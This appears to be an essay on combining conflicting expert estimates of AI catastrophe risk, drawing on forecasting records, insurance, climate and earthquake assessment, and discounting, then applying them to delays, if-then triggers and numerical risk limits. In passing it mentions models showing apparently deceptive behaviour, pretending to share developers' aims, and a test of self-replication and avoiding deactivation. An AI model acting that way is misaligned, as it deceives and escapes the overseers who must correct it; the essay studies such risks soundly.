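The closest thing to a track record for people with high estimates of risk comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

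| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

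These forecasts look better than the tournament's, but the task was easier. The respondents forecast one year ahead during a period of visibly fast progress, whereas the tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead and finished shortly before ChatGPT was released. Even this group's forecasts for computer use, cybersecurity and revenue were too low. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

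Three of the survey's questions were more directly about danger. Respondents estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the risk from its own models in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. These worried forecasters therefore showed no special skill on the questions most closely related to their worry, although three answers are too few to judge by.

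### Turning accuracy into weights

Bayes' rule turns a track record into weights. We multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If the tournament's four AI questions were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would give all four outcomes together a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the AI experts' forecasts about 1 in 500, a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. Someone who started with equal weights would now give the AI experts 98.5% of the weight.

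However, the four outcomes were not independent. Fast general progress in AI made all of them more likely, so anyone who failed to foresee it would probably have missed all four. In the extreme case, the other three outcomes would be certain whenever AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, so the chance of all four would equal the Olympiad figure, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the AI experts. The ratio would then fall to less than 4 to 1, and the AI experts' weight to 79%.

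Even that weight applies only to forecasts of speed. Let t be the chance that the group with the better theory of speed also has the better theory of danger for the same reason. If there is no such link, the record is irrelevant to danger and the weights stay equal. The weight for forecasts of danger is therefore

AI experts' weight = 0.79t + 0.5(1 − t)

The table applies different assumptions to the two groups' median estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% and 3%.

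| Assumption | AI experts' weight | Weighted mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| The record is irrelevant | 50% | 1.7% |
| One shared surprise, t = 25% | 57% | 1.9% |
| One shared surprise, t = 100% | 79% | 2.4% |
| Four independent surprises, t = 100% | 98.5% | 3.0% |

Reweighting can't move the mean outside the range of the original estimates. In the debate study, the sceptics' estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Complete trust in the concerned group would almost double the equally weighted mean, while complete trust in the sceptics would divide it by more than 80. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean would therefore need to change their estimate proportionally far more if the sceptics proved right.

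### How far speed bears on danger

The argument for a fairly high t is that the same outlook may lie behind both forecasts of AI progress and estimates of catastrophic risk. Anyone who predicted AI progress from the sceptics' premise that the world usually changes slowly now has a reason to trust that premise less when estimating the risk. But the danger also depends on whether advanced AI would seek power and whether people could contain it, and mathematics scores can't settle those questions. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% even if progress is rapid can accept that it is rapid without raising that estimate.

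The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament data between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. This is only weak evidence for a low t, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and with so few questions, luck could account for much of the difference between individual scores and so hide a real link.

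The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is almost no evidence for either side. If the concerned group's 20% risk is spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 is about 1.1%. Four years without one would therefore lower the weight on that group's view only from 50% to 49.7%.

Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI's impact, but apparently no one has published a repeat of the tournament's extinction question, which would show whether they have also raised their estimates of risk. In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Evidently, a forecaster can conclude that AI will matter more without becoming pessimistic about it. These answers predate the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, which may have changed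 some minds.

More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would be much stronger evidence for the experts (nine to one) than a "no" would be for the superforecasters (99 to 91).

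## How insurers, climate panels and earthquake assessors handle conflicting experts

People in other fields often have to use conflicting expert estimates long before events show which experts were right. Researchers have tested whether insurers charge more when experts contradict each other than when experts agree that they are unsure. Climate and earthquake assessors have developed formal procedures for handling disagreement, and economists have argued over how to turn a survey of conflicting opinions into a single discount rate.

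### What insurers charge when experts conflict

In 1999 the psychologist Smithson proposed that people find conflict between experts more disturbing than imprecision, in which experts agree on a range, even when the experts are equally believable and the information is equivalent. According to Gajdos and Vergnaud, Smithson's experiments with students, which used verbal statements, supported this. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. The actuaries charged significantly more to insure against a loss when its probability was uncertain, and more for conflict than for imprecision.

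A similar experiment in the United States gave less clear results. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurance professionals, most of them actuaries, to imagine insuring 1,000 homes, each of which would cost the insurer $100,000 if severely damaged. Two risk-modelling firms estimated the annual probability of such damage. They either both said 1%, both gave a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one confidently saying 0.5% and the other 2%. Each participant priced insurance for three hazards, with a different kind of estimate for each. The table shows the geometric mean of the annual premiums for a one-year contract, before administrative costs.

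| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Premiums were 25% higher when the firms shared a range (imprecision) than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when their estimates conflicted. The overall difference between conflict and imprecision was only 4.5%, which could easily be due to chance. Insurers charged more for conflict than for imprecision on floods and hurricanes, but not significantly more. The only significant difference was on fires, where they charged 8% less for conflict than for imprecision, and 29% less if the contract ran for 20 years.

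Cabantous and colleagues expected insurers to charge more when two firms' estimates conflicted, because insurers would take the conflict as a sign that at least one firm was incompetent. In the fire scenario, all the insurers thought both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, compared with 79% of insurers when the firms gave the same range and 60% when the firms conflicted. Yet fire was the scenario in which insurers charged less for conflict than for imprecision, so lower trust did not lead to a higher price. Insurers have long records of house fires and may expect experts to agree about them. For hurricanes, about half the insurers found it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact figure, and slightly fewer found it unusual for them to conflict.

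Even the 25% and 30% surcharges are weak evidence that insurers dislike uncertain probabilities. The agreed figure of 1% is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but their arithmetic mean is 1.25%. An insurer who used the arithmetic mean would expect claims of $1,250 per home rather than $1,000, and would charge 25% more without any dislike of uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues also compared the amounts that insurers added to the expected claim, but they mistakenly calculated the claim from the arithmetic mean as $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average addition was $632 for an agreed 1%, $857 for a shared range and $823 for conflict. An insurer who always added the same percentage would have raised the addition from $632 to $790, which accounts for most of the difference. More of the effect remains in the medians. The median premium equalled the expected claim for an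 agreed 1%, but was 20% above it for a shared range and 54% above it for conflict.

In another experiment, 61 engineering students in Paris showed the opposite preference. They considered a possible loss of €1,000, with the mean of the experts' estimates held constant. When both experts put the risk at 10%, the students on average considered it as bad as a certain loss of €146. The figure rose to €221 when both experts gave a range from 0% to 20%, but fell to €102 when one said 0% and the other 20%. The students probably gave more weight to the expert who said 0% because that expert sounded certain. In a follow-up with 61 students in Rotterdam, imprecise estimates of a 10% risk again seemed worse than conflicting ones, but conflicting estimates no longer seemed better than an agreed 10%. Experts who want influence may therefore have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

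These participants all answered hypothetical questions, and their choices describe behaviour without justifying it. An insurer can also have an ordinary reason to charge more when experts conflict. Suppose claims on the 1,000 homes are independent once the true risk is known. If the risk is known to be 1.25%, the standard deviation of the number of claims is about 3.5. It rises to 5.6 if every risk between 0.5% and 2% is equally likely, and to 8.3 if the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. An insurer who wants stable yearly losses could therefore charge most when experts conflict, even if it trusts them and isn't averse to ambiguity as such.

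### Separate grades for evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, grades evidence and agreement separately rather than relying on a single number to express how sure its experts are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask author teams to grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Teams can then combine the grades into a confidence level, from very low to very high. According to the panel's 2013 technical summary, which GreenFacts reproduces, the evidence grade reflects the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and confidence is a qualitative judgement.

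The panel expresses probabilities on a separate scale. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%, which avoids the confusion that Sherman Kent found over "serious possibility". The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) says the guidance was meant partly to distinguish these measures more clearly and have all the panel's working groups use them consistently.

Grading evidence and agreement separately can distinguish groups of experts whose mean estimates are the same. If everyone says 50% because there is hardly any evidence, the evidence is graded as limited and agreement as high. If two camps have studied a large body of evidence and drawn opposite conclusions, the evidence may be graded as robust but agreement as low. Both cases could fall in the middle of the combined confidence scale, which would hide the difference. A grade of "low agreement" also doesn't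 show whether experts form two camps or are spread evenly between the extremes, so readers still need to see the distribution.

### How a narrower range affects willingness to act

The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5–4°C in 2021. *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2025) examines how this change should affect what a policymaker would pay to prevent climate damage. In the paper's model, large warming does disproportionate harm, so the amount rises with the average of the squared warming, which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for action.

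The table applies the model to someone who adopts the IPCC's estimates outright and to a skeptical policymaker who combines one of the reports with a lower prior estimate.

| Whose estimate | Mean | Standard deviation | Average squared warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 report | 3.2°C | 2.0°C | 14.2 |
| 2021 report | 3.3°C | 0.8°C | 11.5 |
| Doubtful policymaker before reading | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 8.0 |
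| Same person after the 2013 report only | 2.5°C | 1.2°C | 7.6 |
| Same person after the 2021 report only | 3.1°C | 0.7°C | 10.1 |

For someone who adopts the IPCC's estimates, the narrower range is good news and makes them less willing to act. The 2013 report makes the doubtful policymaker expect more warming but also makes them less uncertain. The second effect is slightly larger, so they become a little less willing to act. The 2021 report makes them more willing to act.

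The higher central estimate matters more than the narrower range. In the model, a report makes this policymaker more willing to act only if its median is above about 2.8°C, however wide its range. The median was 2.7°C in 2013 and 3.2°C in 2021. A report with the new median and the old, wider range would still have raised the last column to 9.5. The narrower range raises it further, to 10.1, because the policymaker gives more weight to a more precise report.

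Only part of this applies to the probability of an AI catastrophe. When only the mean probability matters, as in a single decision with no new information expected, a narrower spread of estimates makes no difference to someone who adopts the panel's view. It can still affect how much a doubtful reader changes their own estimate. Suppose an official who puts the risk at 1% reads that experts put it at 10% on average. The official's estimate rises to 2.8% if they give a scattered panel a weight of 20%, and to 6.4% if they give a united one 60%. The spread in estimates of a disaster's size can matter directly, as it does for warming, because losses may grow faster than the number of people affected.

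### Building one distribution from rival earthquake models

In the 1980s, two major studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States and reached very different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two partners asked the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) how to improve such estimates. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that such differences came from the procedures for gathering and combining expert judgements rather than from technical disagreements.

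The committee's procedure, now known as the SSHAC process, has spread to Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. It originally aimed to represent the "center, body, and range" of the views of what the NRC calls the informed technical community, a hypothetical community whose members all know the project's data. Current guidance, in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), refers instead to technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range marks its upper and lower limits. Polling whichever experts are available would not meet this standard, because published models and familiar opinions may cover too little of what is defensible.

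In this process, proponents argue for particular models, while a team of evaluators must judge all of them impartially. In a typical full-scale study, the evaluators first hold a workshop to identify the important issues and the available data. At a second workshop, proponents of rival models defend them against challenges from each other and the evaluators. The evaluators then build a logic tree, in which each branch is a possible model or value with a weight. At a third workshop, they defend a preliminary version before independent reviewers, who follow the project from beginning to end.

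A logic tree can preserve a sharp disagreement. Suppose the evaluators give 60% weight to a model in which dangerous shaking has an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, and 40% to one in which it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 2,200, but engineers can also see that the two models differ by a factor of ten and calculate how much each assumption adds to the uncertainty.

The guidance is also meant to keep evaluators from becoming attached to their first answers. It recommends hiding the absolute level of shaking in early results, so that nobody steers the model towards a familiar or convenient number. It also advises against writing up preliminary models in detail, because people who have worked hard to defend a model become reluctant to change it.

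Evaluators must leave out interpretations they consider indefensible, rather than give them a small weight to seem inclusive. This keeps bad models from distorting the result but gives evaluators considerable power. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study captured the right distribution. Confidence in the result depends on whether the team followed the process, documented its reasons and satisfied the reviewers.

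### Averaging 2,160 discount rates

A discount rate is the annual rate at which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists what rate they thought appropriate for projects to counter climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4%. Weitzman converted each rate into a discount factor, the present value of $1 received at a future date, and averaged the factors rather than the rates.

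An example from Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, shows what this step does. Suppose one economist says 1% and another says 7%. For a benefit 100 years away, continuous compounding gives these factors:

- at 1%, e^(−0.01 × 100) = 0.3679
- at 7%, e^(−0.07 × 100) = 0.0009

The average discount factor is 0.1844. The combined rate that gives this factor is −ln(0.1844)/100, or about 1.7%, although the two rates average 4%. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $184,000 today at the combined rate, compared with $18,000 at a constant 4%. The combined rate falls from 4.0% over one year to 2.8% over 30 years and 1.2% over 400. The decline depends on how widely the two economists disagree. If they had said 3% and 5%, the 100-year rate would have been 3.6%.

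The discount rate falls because the economist who discounts at 7% gives almost no value to anything so far away, so the average depends almost entirely on the economist who discounts at 1%. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls the very long run a dictatorship of the patient. The same mathematics applies to an unknown monthly hazard of AI catastrophe.

Freeman and Groom reply that Weitzman's result depends on why the economists disagreed. Weitzman had asked them what real interest rate "should be used", which could mean either what is fair to future generations or what interest rates will turn out to be. If the answers were ethical judgements, asking more economists would measure the disagreement more accurately but wouldn't reduce it. Averaging the discount factors would then be one defensible way to combine the judgements, and majority voting, which would give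 the median, would be another.

If the economists were instead forecasting the same future interest rate, their disagreement consists of errors, and averaging many forecasts cancels part of those errors. For n independent and unbiased forecasts, the rate over H years is approximately

R(H) = average forecast − σ²H/(2n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts. As n grows, the last term shrinks and the rate stays close to the average at every horizon. Economists read the same research, so their errors are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore also consider the possibility that all 2,160 answers contain only as much information as 12 independent ones. Even then, the 400-year rate is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. The choice between these two cases changes the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide by a factor of three,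 although the survey answers are exactly the same.

### Which practices suit AI risk

Nobody can check estimates of AI-caused extinction against a long record of outcomes, as fire insurers can check a modelling firm against years of claims. The most useful practices for AI risk are therefore those that don't need such a record. The IPCC's separate grades for evidence and agreement are the easiest to adopt. A panel on AI risk could publish them with a histogram of its members' estimates, which would show whether a low agreement grade reflected a split into two camps. Asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as Lohn proposes, would help the panel set the evidence grade.

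The SSHAC process also has a separate team of evaluators, which the debates on AI risk have lacked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptical and concerned participants were all proponents, and each finished with their own estimate. Evaluators could have questioned both groups and built a distribution that included both groups' theories of how AI will develop. The evaluators would be hard to choose, since most people who know the subject well already have a view.

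The rule against indefensible interpretations is much riskier for AI than for earthquakes. Earthquake scientists have recordings of past shaking and broadly shared standards for judging a model. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether a long theoretical argument should count for much. An evaluator could exclude most of the concerned group's case by rejecting such arguments, or much of the sceptics' case by treating history as irrelevant. In the group with nineteen people at 1% and one at 81%, leaving out the dissenter lowers the mean from 5% to 1%. Evaluators of AI risk should therefore publish results with and without any serious view they reject.

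Freeman and Groom's distinction helps in interpreting the surveys. Most disagreement about extinction seems to be factual, as the podcast analysis by Koçak and colleagues suggests, so surveying more experts can in principle add information. But a large survey may contain far less information than its size suggests. The 1,321 AI researchers' estimates had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If their errors were independent and unbiased, the standard error of the 16.2% mean would be only 0.6 points. If their answers contained only as much information as 12 independent ones, it would be 6.6 points. Even 6.6 points would understate the uncertainty if most researchers had made the same mistake, as forecasters did about AI's progress in mathematics. If researchers are split between two incompatible theories, surveying more of them shows how popular each theory is but not which is right.

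People with different values may define catastrophe differently, as some did at the summit on existential security, so some of the spread is not error. Averaging their answers doesn't give a better estimate of the true probability. A survey should first define the outcome and ask about values separately.

Researchers can also ask experts which figures they would accept, not just which they prefer. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and Groom surveyed experts on the discount rate and its separate components. The experts disagreed about the best rate and how to derive it, yet more than three-quarters found the median answer of 2% acceptable. Nobody appears to have asked AI experts which probability of catastrophe they would accept for use in planning. If a majority of sceptical experts and a majority of concerned experts accepted the same figure, a government could plan around it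 while they continued to disagree, though their acceptance wouldn't be evidence that the figure was correct.

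## Choices for a single authority: research, delay, triggers and risk limits

A regulator, a research funder or an AI laboratory can make many decisions alone, even if the sceptical and concerned camps disagree. Some of these decisions require only the average estimate of the risk, while others depend on how and why the estimates differ.

### Research

Spending on AI safety should mostly depend on the average risk estimate. If a safety programme would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists, it reduces the expected risk by about one percentage point, whether half of a panel says 0.12% and half says 20%, or everyone says 10%. The average is not enough if the programme would work better under one theory than under the other. Suppose it would remove a fifth of the risk if the sceptics are right but only a twentieth if the concerned group is right, perhaps because the AI systems that group fears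 would be harder to make safe. The expected reduction is then about half a percentage point, whereas multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness would give 1.3 points.

Research into how large the risk is has to meet a different test, because it is worth funding only if its results could change a decision. The debate study's best crux, whether METR would find that AI models could replicate themselves and avoid deactivation, removed only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair, Blake at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%. An official who thinks Blake and Yael equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 11.6%. A "yes" would raise that estimate to 20.7%, while a "no" would lower it to 8.8%, partly because Blake had thought a "no" more likely than Yael had, so that result would be evidence for Blake's view.

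If the official would approve a project only at a risk below 5%, neither answer would change the decision, so the crux is worth nothing. If the project instead gains 1 when it is safe and loses 9 when it isn't, the threshold is 10%, and a "no" would lead the official to go ahead. The crux is then worth 0.09, about a fifth of the 0.49 that the official would gain by learning which forecaster was right. A question that barely narrows a disagreement can still be worth funding when the official's own estimate is close to the threshold.

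The answer to this crux was due by the end of 2030, too late for a decision in 2027. Funders should therefore favour questions that they can answer before the decision and on which the camps' forecasts differ. Even when a panel agrees, funders should ask individual members what would change their minds.

### Delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new frontier model to improve later models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent a future in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

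Whether such a wait makes sense depends on what people could find out during it. Suppose a new model may have a serious flaw that it would pass on to its successors, and finding the flaw in time would avoid the whole loss. Waiting is then worthwhile if

chance of a flaw × chance that the wait reveals it × loss avoided > cost of waiting

If the loss from a flaw is 20 times the loss from waiting, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the chance that waiting reveals it, exceeds 5%. If experts put the chance of a flaw at 10% on average, waiting must therefore have a more than 50% chance of revealing it. This holds whether all the experts say 10%, or half say 0% and half say 20%. If the flaw would show up only after the model had helped to build its successor, waiting would not reveal it, however worried the experts were.

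A delay of two or three months won't show which side is right about catastrophe by 2100. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views, and most of the debate study's cruxes had deadlines years away. The delay is worthwhile only if testers learn enough about the model being delayed. They could, because the most informative tests are slow. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) contrasts quick tests of a model's knowledge with experiments in which volunteers try laboratory tasks with the model's help. The experiments are more relevant to the danger but take much longer. Nobody appears to have measured how much more testers find in 90 days than in 14.

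Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and will apply it after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

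Even if a delay brings no new information, it can be useful if people spend it making the technology safer. Amodei argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so he rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. According to the Straits Times report, the delay let it move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That count doesn't show how much the danger fell. The value of such repairs depends on the average risk and on how much of it they remove, so disagreement among experts is no reason to put them off.

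How much time a delay gains depends on what it stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled several versions of a delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small. His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

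| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
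| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | 1 year |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and all these estimates are very uncertain. The six-week delay gains so little time in his model because other research continues meanwhile. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, because Amodei means how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, and Lifland means how much it postpones the danger. An authority that wants time to learn should look for measures that gain a lot of time for each week of commercial disadvantage.

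People who agree on the risk may still disagree about how much would be lost by stopping. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating too little would be far worse than regulating too much, and that a society that stopped AI development would probably restart it if AI was worth having. If so, a stop would keep the choice open and lose little. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, however, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. A survey of extinction probabilities can't settle this disagreement, so an authority considering a long delay should ask experts separately about rivals, restarts and lost benefits.

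### Triggers

An if-then commitment specifies in advance which protections a developer must have in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. The developer must delay the model's release or development until those protections are in place. In the Carnegie Endowment's main example, a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release it only in a form that reliably prevented determined users from getting that help, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

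Such a rule can suit people with very different forecasts. Suppose the protections would cost $1 billion. Someone who gives the capability a 1% chance of appearing expects the rule to cost $10 million, plus the cost of testing. Someone who gives it a 30% chance expects to spend $300 million on protections, but also thinks the protections are more likely to be needed. The Carnegie Endowment paper calls the rule a potentially appealing compromise for this reason. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) similarly argues that organizations that can't agree on probabilities can still disclose what they would do if harm seemed imminent.

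The compromise works when people disagree about whether the condition will be met, but fails when they disagree about what it would mean. If METR found that models could replicate and avoid deactivation, Yael's estimate would rise by nearly eight points and Blake's would hardly change. Blake might agree to a rule triggered by that finding because it seemed unlikely to apply, but would see little reason for the rule once it did apply. The median sceptic's estimate in the study would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, which could be enough to justify moderately expensive protections.

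Unfortunately, the compromise seems not to work for much of the disagreement about extinction. Both groups in the debate study expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but their estimates of the risk still differed widely. If-then rules look more promising for weapons. A sceptic who doubts that AI would ever seek power can agree that terrorists would, and that a model with expert knowledge could help them.

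Even when both camps accept a condition, they may not agree that a model has met it. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompts, further training or better tools, and a model that seems to have it may have memorized similar tasks. Anthropic has tried to apply such conditions since 2023. In its account of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says that preset capability levels were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models had clearly approached some of these levels, but evaluations couldn't show whether the models had passed them. Anthropic put the protections tied to those levels in place anyway, and concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action.

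The wording of a threshold can be ambiguous too. In April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify one that referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. By November METR had found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the exact definition mattered.

When the evidence is ambiguous, each camp can read it in its own way, so the outcome depends on what the rule requires by default. Under a plain if-then rule, development continues until someone shows that the model is dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends adding a buffer, so that protections apply once tests suggest a capability is near. A "safety case" instead requires the company to show that the model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He doubts it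 would work because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under pressure to let companies continue.

Westover prefers rules that need no such judgement, such as keeping every model out of AI research for its first six months. Compliance with that rule is easy to check, but a sceptic has much less reason to accept it, because it restricts developers whether or not anything dangerous appears. He also gives the sceptics' best argument against safety cases, which is that they might delay development too long and let an adversary get ahead. The authority therefore has to choose between a rule that both camps might accept but would later dispute and one that is clear from the start but only one camp wants.

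There is also a risk that nobody acts when the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done these things, and development has continued. People may abandon their conditions when keeping to them would require sacrifices, or the conditions may have been poor ones, as some participants in the debate study suspected of laboratory demonstrations that seemed too easy to produce. The remedy for both problems is to write down beforehand which test would count, who would judge it and what would follow. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of such plans, with bonds that organizations would forfeit if they failed to act. Before adopting a trigger, the authority could also show both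 camps some invented test results and ask whether each would meet the condition. If they disagree about the invented results, they will probably disagree about real ones.

### Numerical risk limits

Suppose a regulator forbids any project with more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator could apply this limit to the mean of a panel's estimates, or forbid a project when more than a set share of the panel, such as a quarter, puts the risk above 10%. The table applies both rules to invented panels.

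| Panel | Mean | Share above 10% | Rule on the mean | Rule on the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 9% | 9% | 0% | Allow | Allow |
| Nineteen people at 1%, one at 81% | 5% | 5% | Allow | Allow |
| 80% of members at 1%, 20% at 60% | 12.8% | 20% | Forbid | Allow |
| 70% of members at 1%, 30% at 12% | 4.3% | 30% | Allow | Forbid |
| Half at 0.12%, half at 20% | 10.06% | 50% | Forbid | Forbid |

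The rule on the share doesn't depend on how far above the limit an estimate lies, so 12% and 60% count the same. In effect, it applies the 10% limit to the panel's 75th percentile. If the required share were one half, it would apply the limit to the median, and if a single high estimate were enough, it would be a worst-case rule. Choosing a quarter is therefore a decision about how cautious to be.

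Panel members could also manipulate each rule in a different way. If everyone on a panel of twenty says 1%, two members can push the mean above the limit by switching to 100%. Under the rule on the share, six members would have to switch, but each would only need to say 11%, and an exaggerated 11% would be hard to tell from a sincere one.

In real surveys, the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. The 2023 survey of AI researchers fails both rules, with a mean of 16.2% and about a quarter of answers at roughly 20% or higher. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for the risk of extinction by 2100 was 3%, with a quarter of them at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less. That puts them on the borderline of the rule on the share. Their mean could be anywhere from about 4% to 29% given these figures alone, so we can't tell whether they fail the rule on the mean. Three-quarters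 of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, so they easily pass the rule on the share.

The mean is the better basis for a limit on expected harm if the regulator has no reason to trust some members more than others. The share is still useful as a check. The two rules can conflict only when some estimates are above the limit and others are below it, and then a study of who is right might change the decision. A regulator could approve a project that passes both rules, refuse one that fails both, and order further study of one that passes only one. If there are many projects, the regulator also needs a limit on their total risk. Ten projects with independent risks of 9% would each pass, but together they would have a 61% chance of at least one catastrophe.

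The last panel in the table shows that whether a panel meets a numerical limit can depend on how its estimates are averaged. Its arithmetic mean is 0.06 percentage points above the limit, while the geometric mean of its odds gives 1.7%, which is well below it.

### Whether the numbers should count at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments should not use estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing in history resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids with physics and the record of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will control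 it. The third way is personal judgement, but people's judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

In their view, a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because scoring rules can hardly detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. By the same rough formula, detecting someone who never went below 20% would take only about 600 forecasts with a logarithmic score. The calculation is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a record can separate 1% from one in a million and a weaker reason to doubt that it can separate 1% from 20%, although nobody has even 600 comparable events for AI catastrophe.

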